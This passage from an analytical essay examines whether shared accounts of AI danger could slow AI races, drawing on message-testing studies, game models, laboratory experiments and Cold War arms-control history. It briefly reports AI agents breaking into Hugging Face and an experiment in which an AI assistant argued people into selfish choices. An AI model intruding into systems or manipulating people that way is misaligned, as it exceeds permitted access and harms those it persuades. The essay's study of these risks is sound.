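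Extinction may also have done badly because it sounded hypothetical, and that can change. In August 2026 the consulting firm Engagious ran focus groups on a script about AI's dangers, described in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). The first version cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, and participants thought the future dangers it described were speculation. Before the second round, the full story emerged of how AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The consultants replaced the three names with that story. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the future dangers no longer struck them as fearmongering. The groups were small and participants were not randomly assigned, and the second groups may have differed from the first in other ways. But the change fits the pattern on LessWrong, where posts about concrete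 misuse became more common after ChatGPT. It also means a ranking of messages from October 2025 may already be out of date.

A more elaborate way to make a distant danger feel near is to have people help write a story about how it would affect them. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that asks people about their circumstances, opens the story, and suggests phrases as they continue it. The topics were cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, so the results apply to AI risk only by analogy. The researchers compared writing these stories with reading an expert's story on the same topic and with using the program to write about something unrelated.

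The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 moves the average person past about 69% of the comparison group.

| Topic and participants | Closeness, against expert story | Closeness, against unrelated writing | Policy support, against expert story | Policy support, against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
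| Science funding, 1,007 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack, 894 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Both dangers came to feel closer by nearly the same amount, but support for action rose much more for satellites than for science funding. The researchers had expected this because science funding is more polarizing. The effects also tended to be larger among people who knew little about the topic beforehand. Superintelligence is unfamiliar to most voters and not yet firmly partisan, so personal stories about it might work as well as those about satellites. This is an untested guess, and a program that helps people imagine an AI catastrophe could just as easily help them imagine losing a war to China.

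Even a successful campaign about jobs or data centres would not make rival companies or governments agree about the danger of AI. Someone who signs a petition about electricity bills has taken no position on superintelligence. Such campaigns could reduce competition only through the rules they produced. Rules that blocked data centres might do so, whatever the protesters' reasons. Rules that protected children from AI companions would be worthwhile for their own sake, but would hardly affect a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, let alone one between America and China.

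### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026 and answered the same questions before and after it. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

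About 180 people came, and 89 of them could be matched across both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. A few people moving up one range were enough to raise the median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

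Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. That is too few experts to mean much, but the pattern is consistent with the satellite experiment, in which newcomers also moved further.

The study had no control group, so it can't show that the talk caused the whole change. Some people may revise an estimate just because they are asked for it again. Others may have felt they should be polite to Soares, who had come to warn them that they were in danger and was also one of the researchers. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the result would overstate the talk's effect. Kestin and Soares could easily have dealt with much of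 this by having a random half of the audience answer the follow-up questions just before the talk.

The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to attend an event about a book with that title are probably either easier to persuade or have less room to change their views.

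The event is consistent with the campaigners' finding that extinction is a weak message. Soares's listeners came to think a catastrophe more likely, as did the readers of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines. Trippenbach and colleagues and Social Change Lab wanted to know what would make people act, and people can believe a warning without feeling able to do anything about it.

### Officials, rival messages and time

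Very few participants in these experiments could slow down an AI programme. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have surveyed political elites much less often than the public or AI experts. None of the experiments tested messages on the heads of AI companies.

The main exception is a field experiment in Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and some only described the think tank. Compared with the plain description, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information increased it by 28%. Legislators engaged equally with ethical and economic framings. The researchers' summary for a London School of Economics blog, *In shaping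 AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), adds that this was true regardless of party.

This is some evidence against the idea that politicians respond only to competitiveness. But engaging with an email takes much less commitment than voting for a bill, and a 34% increase can still be a small number of offices if few respond to unsolicited messages. State legislators in 2021 also had little to do with rivalry between superpowers. Some evidence hints that warnings about extinction may work better on politicians than on the public. Although the LessWrong essay argues against leading with extinction, it credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with using catastrophic risk to win public backing for AI safety measures from more than a hundred British parliamentarians. But nobody randomized whom the team approached, and supporting a statement commits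 a backbencher to very little.

Real audiences also hear replies to a message. A senator who hears a warning about AI may hear from Nvidia the next day. Zhang and Dafoe's participants read either about the risks of an arms race or about the need to stay ahead of China, but no one read both. An experiment that presented both messages, in either order, would show much better whether the warning still persuades people or whether they absorb it into the race narrative. Kestin's questions at Harvard came closest to this, but everyone in the room heard them, so there was no comparison group.

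Most of these studies also stop too soon. Zhang and Dafoe, Hoes and Gilardi, and Kestin and Soares all recorded opinions at the same sitting or on the same evening, when the message was freshest. Most studies also measured opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. Petitions are a better measure. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) used signatures on Change.org in an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in America, Germany and Italy, and found widespread pessimism about work but no strong political polarization. But signing takes only a moment, and signers lose nothing if a rival refuses to sign. People at least have something to lose in experiments where they play a race for money.

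## Game models and laboratory races

A story about AI can change what a government or company does by changing what it expects to gain or lose. Game models specify these expectations exactly by assigning each side a payoff for every combination of options. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which neither side would do better by switching alone.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two rivals each choose whether to pace their AI development or race. At first, neither believes in a shared danger. If both pace, each gets 6. If both race, each gets 5, because they spend more and neither gains a lead. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0.

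| Belief and choice | Payoff if the rival paces | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| No shared danger, pace | 6 | 0 |
| No shared danger, race | 10 | 5 |
| Shared catastrophe, pace | 6 | −3 |
| Shared catastrophe, race | 4 | −2.5 |

Without a shared danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score 5, although both would score 6 if they both paced.

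Now suppose both come to believe that racing could cause a catastrophe worth −10 to each, with a 30% chance if one side races and a 50% chance if both do. A lone racer expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, and the side left behind expects 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−10) = −3. If both race, each expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2.5. The technology is the same as before, but racing is no longer the better response to a rival who paces, so the game is now an assurance game.

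Pacing is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to pace. If p is the probability that the rival paces, pacing is worth 6p − 3(1 − p), or 9p − 3, and racing is worth 4p − 2.5(1 − p), or 6.5p − 2.5. Pacing is worth more when 2.5p exceeds 0.5, which means p must be above 0.2. The threshold is low because a side that paces against a racer does only half a point worse than if it had raced too.

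If only one side believes in the danger, the other still has the original payoffs and races. The believer expects this and races as well, because its payoff is −2.5 if it races and −3 if it doesn't, even though it expects a 50% chance of catastrophe. The same thing can happen when both believe but neither knows that the other does. A public declaration like the one at Bletchley could help a little, because each government sees the other sign, but a government that didn't believe the declaration could sign it too.

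The one-sided result depends on how bad the believer thinks the catastrophe would be. At −13 instead of −10, pacing against an opponent who is certain to race is worth −3.9 and racing −4, so the believer would hold back alone. Someone who expects human extinction would presumably choose a number far below −13. But that person would hold back alone only if they also thought a second racer added to the danger, as it does here by raising the risk from 30% to 50%. If the risk were 50% as soon as one side raced, holding back alone would not reduce it.

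### Enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race that later papers cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

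A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team then avoids the loss e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, so it lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en). With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and disaster follows half the time. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

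Narratives could change enmity more easily than the model's other terms. The technology largely determines μ, and changing n requires mergers or new entrants. The scale runs from 0 for a disaster to 1 for a team's own success, so enmity measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. A story can therefore lower enmity by making the rival seem less threatening or the disaster seem worse. A team that values its own success at 10, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −10 has an enmity of 10/20, or 0.5. If it comes to value the disaster at −30, its enmity falls to 10/40, or 0.25, even though its view of the rival hasn't changed. The strong race narrative raises enmity towards 1. However, some enmity comes from real conflicts of interest, which a new story about AI would not remove.

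Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can raise the risk. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

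A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, since it will probably not win anyway. If both teams are weak, the winner will be a team that has cut safety. When everyone knows both capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The weaker team can overtake the leader only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. That is worth doing if enmity is high and the gap is small, so a leader with a close rival has to cut its own safety to stay in front. The leader's safety level equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead gives the leader time for safety therefore holds in this model, provided the leader doesn't have to race to get that lead.

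This finding is about knowledge of capabilities. It gives no reason to keep quiet about danger, because every team in the model already knows exactly how safety affects the risk of disaster. It also depends on each team choosing its safety level only once.

### Firms that know the danger and race anyway

The shared-danger hypothesis is hardest to reconcile with models in which everyone already accepts the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes doom less likely but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

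In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that stays out will suffer from a catastrophe anyway, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

These firms already know that AI might kill everyone, so a campaigner who warned them would be telling them nothing new. Their incentives drive the race, whatever story they or anyone else tells. A story could still help indirectly, by persuading governments to change those incentives. The model also offers an explanation, besides marketing and regulatory capture, for why executives warn about AI while building it. As Bueno de Mesquita points out, a firm may want industry-wide rules because they would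 relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses when the number of firms passes a critical level. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, so a limit on computing power could backfire. Whether today's handful of frontier developers is above or below the critical level depends on things nobody has measured, such as how much risk a given amount of safety work removes.

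Even the effect of adding firms depends on the assumptions. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier modelled players who push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which none of them may survive. In this model, most of the danger comes from adding a second competitor, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to spread a warning gradually, because persuading the cautious players first would not change those levels.

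*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains the starkest version of the argument for racing. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it, and attributes states' willingness to race to a "cancellation effect". The worked example can illustrate this effect. Suppose the rival is certain to race, and that its racing alone already creates the full 50% risk. Pacing is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5, and racing is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2.5. The catastrophe contributes −5 to both sums. Replacing −10 with −1,000 would lower both equally and leave racing 2.5 better, so a more frightening account of the catastrophe would not change the choice. The paper's remedies, well-designed legal liability and sharing the prize, change the payoffs directly.

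The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The more the leading firm's capability exceeds what current safety knowledge can handle, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only pacing when it is high. In between, either can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A believable warning could move firms out of the low-risk case and into one where pacing can be an equilibrium.

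The models' results differ largely because they are based on different assumptions about what there is to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously, and a leader that pauses keeps earning them. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms compete to reach AGI first, and arriving second is worth much less. If a lead of a few months will be decisive, as some people believe, the race resembles the second model and warnings do little. Warnings could work if AI remains an ordinary industry with several profitable suppliers, but many people who expect this doubt that the danger is large.

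Fudenberg and Koh also differ from the 2013 model on information. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information did harm in the 2013 model, where teams chose only once. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can resume racing, which is closer to how companies and governments behave, so concealment is probably the greater danger in practice.

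Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much each of two incentives contributes to racing. Labs compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In the main calculation, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. A common rule that served the labs' own joint interests would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of this gap in risk, but its share depends on the order in which the two incentives are removed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

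The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, which partly explains why the contest plays such a large role. A more robust result is that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. A narrative that made each lab care about the danger to all the others would remove one reason to race, but the labs would still compete for the prize.

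### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a race for money. They analysed data from 338 online participants, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid more in the round itself, as the table shows.

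| Player's choice | Payment if the rival plays Safe | Payment if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two players split the prize if they were level. A player who won or tied then risked losing everything earned in the race. That risk was the treatment's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

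Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

One reason may be the size of the prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player gets ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it, so their expected payoff is 99.

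The more interesting results came from analyses the researchers had not planned. When two players were level, one who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had played Unsafe in the previous round. When both had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with odds of choosing Unsafe about a quarter lower. The paper's title overstates this second effect, which was barely statistically significant and lost significance when the analysis left out players' first moves. The effect also disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe.

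Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, since each move depends on everything before it. The associations still fit an assurance game, in which players do what they expect each other to do. But nobody in the experiment heard a story about the danger, and the setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the study can't show whether a warning about a shared catastrophe would have slowed anyone down. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the work.

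### A flood and two kinds of advice

Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, tested persuasion in a game about a shared danger, a fictional flood. They recruited 1,283 people and put them in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to give towards flood defences. If the group gave at least 6 tokens per player, everyone kept their remaining tokens. If it gave less, there was an 80% chance that they all lost them. Participants got $3 for taking part and could earn up to $2.50 more.

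This is also an assurance game. If the other four players give 24 tokens between them, a player who adds 6 keeps 4 for certain, while one who adds nothing has a 20% chance of keeping 10, worth 2 on average. If the others give nothing, adding 6 leaves an average of only 0.8, so it is better to keep everything.

Some groups played without advice. In others, players made a provisional choice, received advice and then made a final choice. The advice was either a short fixed message that encouraged high contributions or a conversation with an AI assistant. The assistant had instructions to argue for either higher or lower contributions. In half of the groups with an assistant, it adapted its arguments to whether the player had seemed cooperative or individualistic in an earlier test.

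| Treatment | Average contribution (tokens) | Rounds in which the group met its target, out of 5 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed cooperative message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalized | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalized | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

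The cooperative assistant's effect on contributions faded after the first round or so, while the selfish assistant's effect lasted throughout the game, even though its advice left players poorer on average. If people react to stories about AI in the same way, arguments excusing racing would have an advantage over arguments for restraint.

The comparison was not quite fair, however, because the selfish assistant usually suggested giving two or three tokens less, while the cooperative one suggested giving about one more. Groups without a message were also giving slightly more than the 6 tokens per player they needed, so they had little reason to raise their contributions and plenty of room to cut them. Møller and colleagues have shown that a group that is already cooperating is easy to break up. Rivals in an AI race would have to start cooperating first, and the fixed message, which is closest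 to a speech or an open letter, made almost no difference.

### Is racing in nobody's interest?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. A side that races alone gets 4, mutual restraint gives each side 3, mutual racing gives each side 2, and a side left behind gets 0. They then revise two of these payoffs, while asking readers to take only the order of the numbers seriously.

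First they lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1. They list several catastrophes that a race makes more likely, including preventive war, misuse and a gradual transfer of power to machines. They argue that solving the technical alignment problem would remove only one of these. Racing also undermines safety research, because a test that detects a dangerous ability is useful only if the developer can stop when a model fails it.

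They also lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. A decisive strategic advantage might require a lead of many steps in capability, and a rival falling behind can steal a finished model or sabotage the leader's data centres. Their point about speed is harder for supporters of racing to answer. If AI improves itself fast enough to create such a lead, the leader is also more likely to lose control of it, in which case nobody has the advantage.

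These revisions alone do not make pacing the better choice. Pacing and racing now both give 3 against a rival who paces, but against one who races, racing gives 1 and pacing gives 0. A side with any doubt that its rival will pace would therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cooperation would bring further benefits, such as joint safety research. Those benefits would make pacing the better response to a rival who paces, producing an assurance game, but a side that expected its rival to race would still do better by racing.

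The strongest argument for racing combines that result with the cancellation effect. On this argument, the rival will race whatever happens and its race will create most of the danger, so a country that stays behind faces the same catastrophe with no chance of winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race. They reply that no real rival is certain to, and that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race.

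Most of their case depends on that influence. Suppose, for illustration, that racing makes the rival certain to race too, which gives a payoff of 1. Pacing has an expected payoff of 3 times the chance that the rival also paces, so pacing is better if that chance is above one in three. If the rival would behave the same either way, pacing has no advantage on these numbers.

There is some evidence that rivals respond to restraint by becoming more cautious themselves. Players in the laboratory race were more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down. The labs in Gan's model also respond, but only partly. None of this evidence involves governments. A government cannot respond to restraint that it can't see, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasize ways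 of checking that others comply.

Game models also cover deterrence, in which each side threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study of the United States and China, suggests that such threats would arise naturally. In its simplest game, cooperation produces the most growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Deterrence would slow both sides even if neither trusted the other. But it works only if each side believes in advance that the other sees advanced AI as extremely dangerous or decisive and will act on that belief. A government that had missed or dismissed the warning might press ahead and provoke an attack, possibly a nuclear one.

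Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a race leaves everyone worse off than mutual restraint, at least if the danger is roughly as large as they think. Their stronger claim, that racing is in no single actor's interest, holds only when rivals can observe each other and are willing to respond. If a rival has already committed itself or hides its work, a self-interested government might still choose to race, even if it fully understood the danger.

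## Shared accounts of danger in earlier arms races

In earlier arms races, governments usually did not know what the other side had built. In the 1940s and 1950s, Americans twice raced to overcome a lead that their rival did not have. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, each based on a shared view of a danger. The Soviet Union largely complied with the ABM Treaty but secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

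### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he would turn the discovery into a weapon first. One of them, Leo Szilard, drafted a letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. They warned President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

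The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first was reasonable, but it was out of date by 1942. German army officials had concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. American leaders did not know this and planned as if Germany might succeed. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people.

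In November 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory the next month because his reason for joining was gone. Almost everyone else stayed. Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima in August.

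This is an imperfect test of what happens when the reason for a race disappears, because the war with Japan gave the project a second enemy. But the physicists had asked for a bomb because of Germany. By 1944 the project was a huge organisation with a nearly finished product, and its members found other reasons to finish it.

Building the atomic bomb first did not make the United States safe for long. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) points out that the American monopoly brought great influence but lasted only four years, and that the race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever. President Kennedy put the chance of disaster during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. America would not necessarily have been safer without the bomb, since Stalin had started his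 own programme during the war. The case is better evidence that the first country to build a decisive weapon cannot count on keeping its lead, especially since Soviet spies at Los Alamos helped end the American monopoly.

### Counting Soviet missiles

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The table compares American analysts' estimates with what the Soviet Union had.

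| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies, December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| Intelligence agencies, August 1958 | Capacity to have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Air Force analysts during the controversy | Possibly hundreds |
| CIA analysts during the controversy | No more than a dozen |
| Intelligence agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
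| Air Force intelligence chief, September 1961 | About 50 launchers |
| Actual number | 4 |

Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the actual number and the two estimates from the controversy. The estimate of 500 was a judgement about what Soviet factories could produce, but it was easy to mistake for a forecast of what they would produce. People can make the same mistake when they cite the quality of Chinese AI models as evidence that Beijing has decided to race to AGI.

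Several groups had reasons to spread the belief. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missiles to intimidate the West. The US Air Force wanted more missiles, and Democrats wanted to accuse a Republican president of neglecting defence. A 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* concedes that the official estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it, though the agency was defending its own work. Citing the political scientist Jack Snyder, Rendall and colleagues liken the AI industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

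The Air Force's intelligence chief still expected about 50 Soviet launchers after the other agencies had cut their estimates. He gave four reasons in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), which the US State Department has since published. One treated hostility as evidence of capability, stating that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". This argument is hard for people who already believe in the race to refute, because a rival's hostile behavior always seems to confirm it.

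Better intelligence eventually showed that the missile gap was in America's favour. According to Military Wiki, the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined photographs from Corona spy satellites in January 1961. Gilpatric had strongly believed that the Soviets were ahead, but the photographs showed no launchers. According to an essay from the CIA, spies, intercepted communications and photographs together supplied the missing information late that year.

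Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and Day rejects the popular story that nobody told Kennedy the truth about it until he became president. His administration still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It had other reasons, such as wanting a force that could survive a surprise attack, but correcting the claim of a gap did not remove the demand for missiles.

Gilpatric announced America's superiority in a speech in October 1961. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his weakness in long-range missiles. The Soviet long-range force then grew substantially, reaching 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, according to a later estimate published by the US State Department. The Soviet Union would probably have built many of those missiles whatever Americans believed, so belief in the gap was at most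 partly self-fulfilling. Correcting a false belief about a rival's strength can still frighten the rival if the correction reveals how far behind it is.

### How arms-control ideas reached Moscow

Some of the people involved in the missile-gap scare later argued for restraint. Jerome Wiesner was staff director of the Gaither study, a secret 1957 report to President Eisenhower that helped spread alarm about Soviet missiles. But he came away from it convinced that no defence could protect Americans in a nuclear war as long as the Soviet Union was willing to match their efforts.

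Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, describes people like Wiesner as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. He asks how their ideas became a treaty. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on experts' theories about how such a war might start. On Adler's account, American experts developed the theory of arms control, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and shaped the ABM Treaty.

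The central idea was that defending a country against missiles could make war more likely. If one side builds a defence, the other needs more missiles to get through it, so both spend more. The defence also works best against a weakened attack, so a government that strikes first and destroys most of its enemy's missiles might hope to stop the rest. An enemy that fears this has a reason to fire early. Both sides are therefore safer if neither can protect its cities. Many people thought this perverse, and Adler notes that most American military officers found the new theories odd.

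Soviet leaders did not at first accept the case against missile defence. At a summit in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin told President Johnson that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. By then experts from the two countries had been meeting for a decade, notably at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear danger, which Rotblat had helped to found after leaving Los Alamos. The American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defence at one in 1964. In May 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty with the United States that limited each country to two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each site.

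There are at least three other explanations for that change. One is that missile defences were expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm them for less money by adding warheads. America's planned system was also unpopular with people who lived near the proposed sites, and it survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969. Parity may have mattered more. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had as many ICBMs as the United States, so it could accept limits without accepting permanent inferiority. In 1946, when only America had the bomb, the Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Finally, satellites allowed each country to check the other's missile sites without sending inspectors.

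These conditions explain why the two governments could agree in 1972 better than they explain the terms. Two countries short of money could have cut their offensive missiles and kept their defences, which is closer to what Kosygin had wanted. The arms controllers' ideas help to explain why they limited their defences instead. But Soviet leaders may simply have feared that American technology would produce the better defence, and wanted to stop it. Records of Soviet officials using the arms controllers' reasoning among themselves would support Adler's argument more strongly than the treaty's consistency with that reasoning does.

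Adler's account supports a modest form of the shared-danger hypothesis. Two rivals that already had reasons to want some restraint used a common theory to identify which restraint would make both safer. The experts did not need to agree on everything. Adler describes their community as several factions with common ground against their opponents. Some people who wanted complete disarmament supported arms control as a temporary measure. That coalition resembles the ones Stix and Maas recommend for AI.

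Policies that experts agree on can still falter or be abandoned. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on nuclear cooperation between America and Russia, finds that many programmes that expert networks backed in the 1990s later faltered. Others often attribute these failures to high-level politics and changing national interests. The United States also left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

### A ban that nobody could check

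In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. His advisers considered them unpredictable and of little use to a country that already had nuclear weapons, and feared that others could copy them cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling them. Its preamble calls their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", which is a stronger public account of a common danger than anything in the Bletchley declaration.

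Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded their biological weapons programme. From the mid-1970s much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

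The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons agency, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If he was right about their beliefs, the case resembles an assurance game that failed because neither side could see the other's restraint. Soviet leaders may also have wanted an advantage over countries that had disarmed, in which case they would have cheated even with proof that America was complying. Inspections could have reassured Soviet leaders if they were cheating out of suspicion, and exposed them if they were seeking an advantage.

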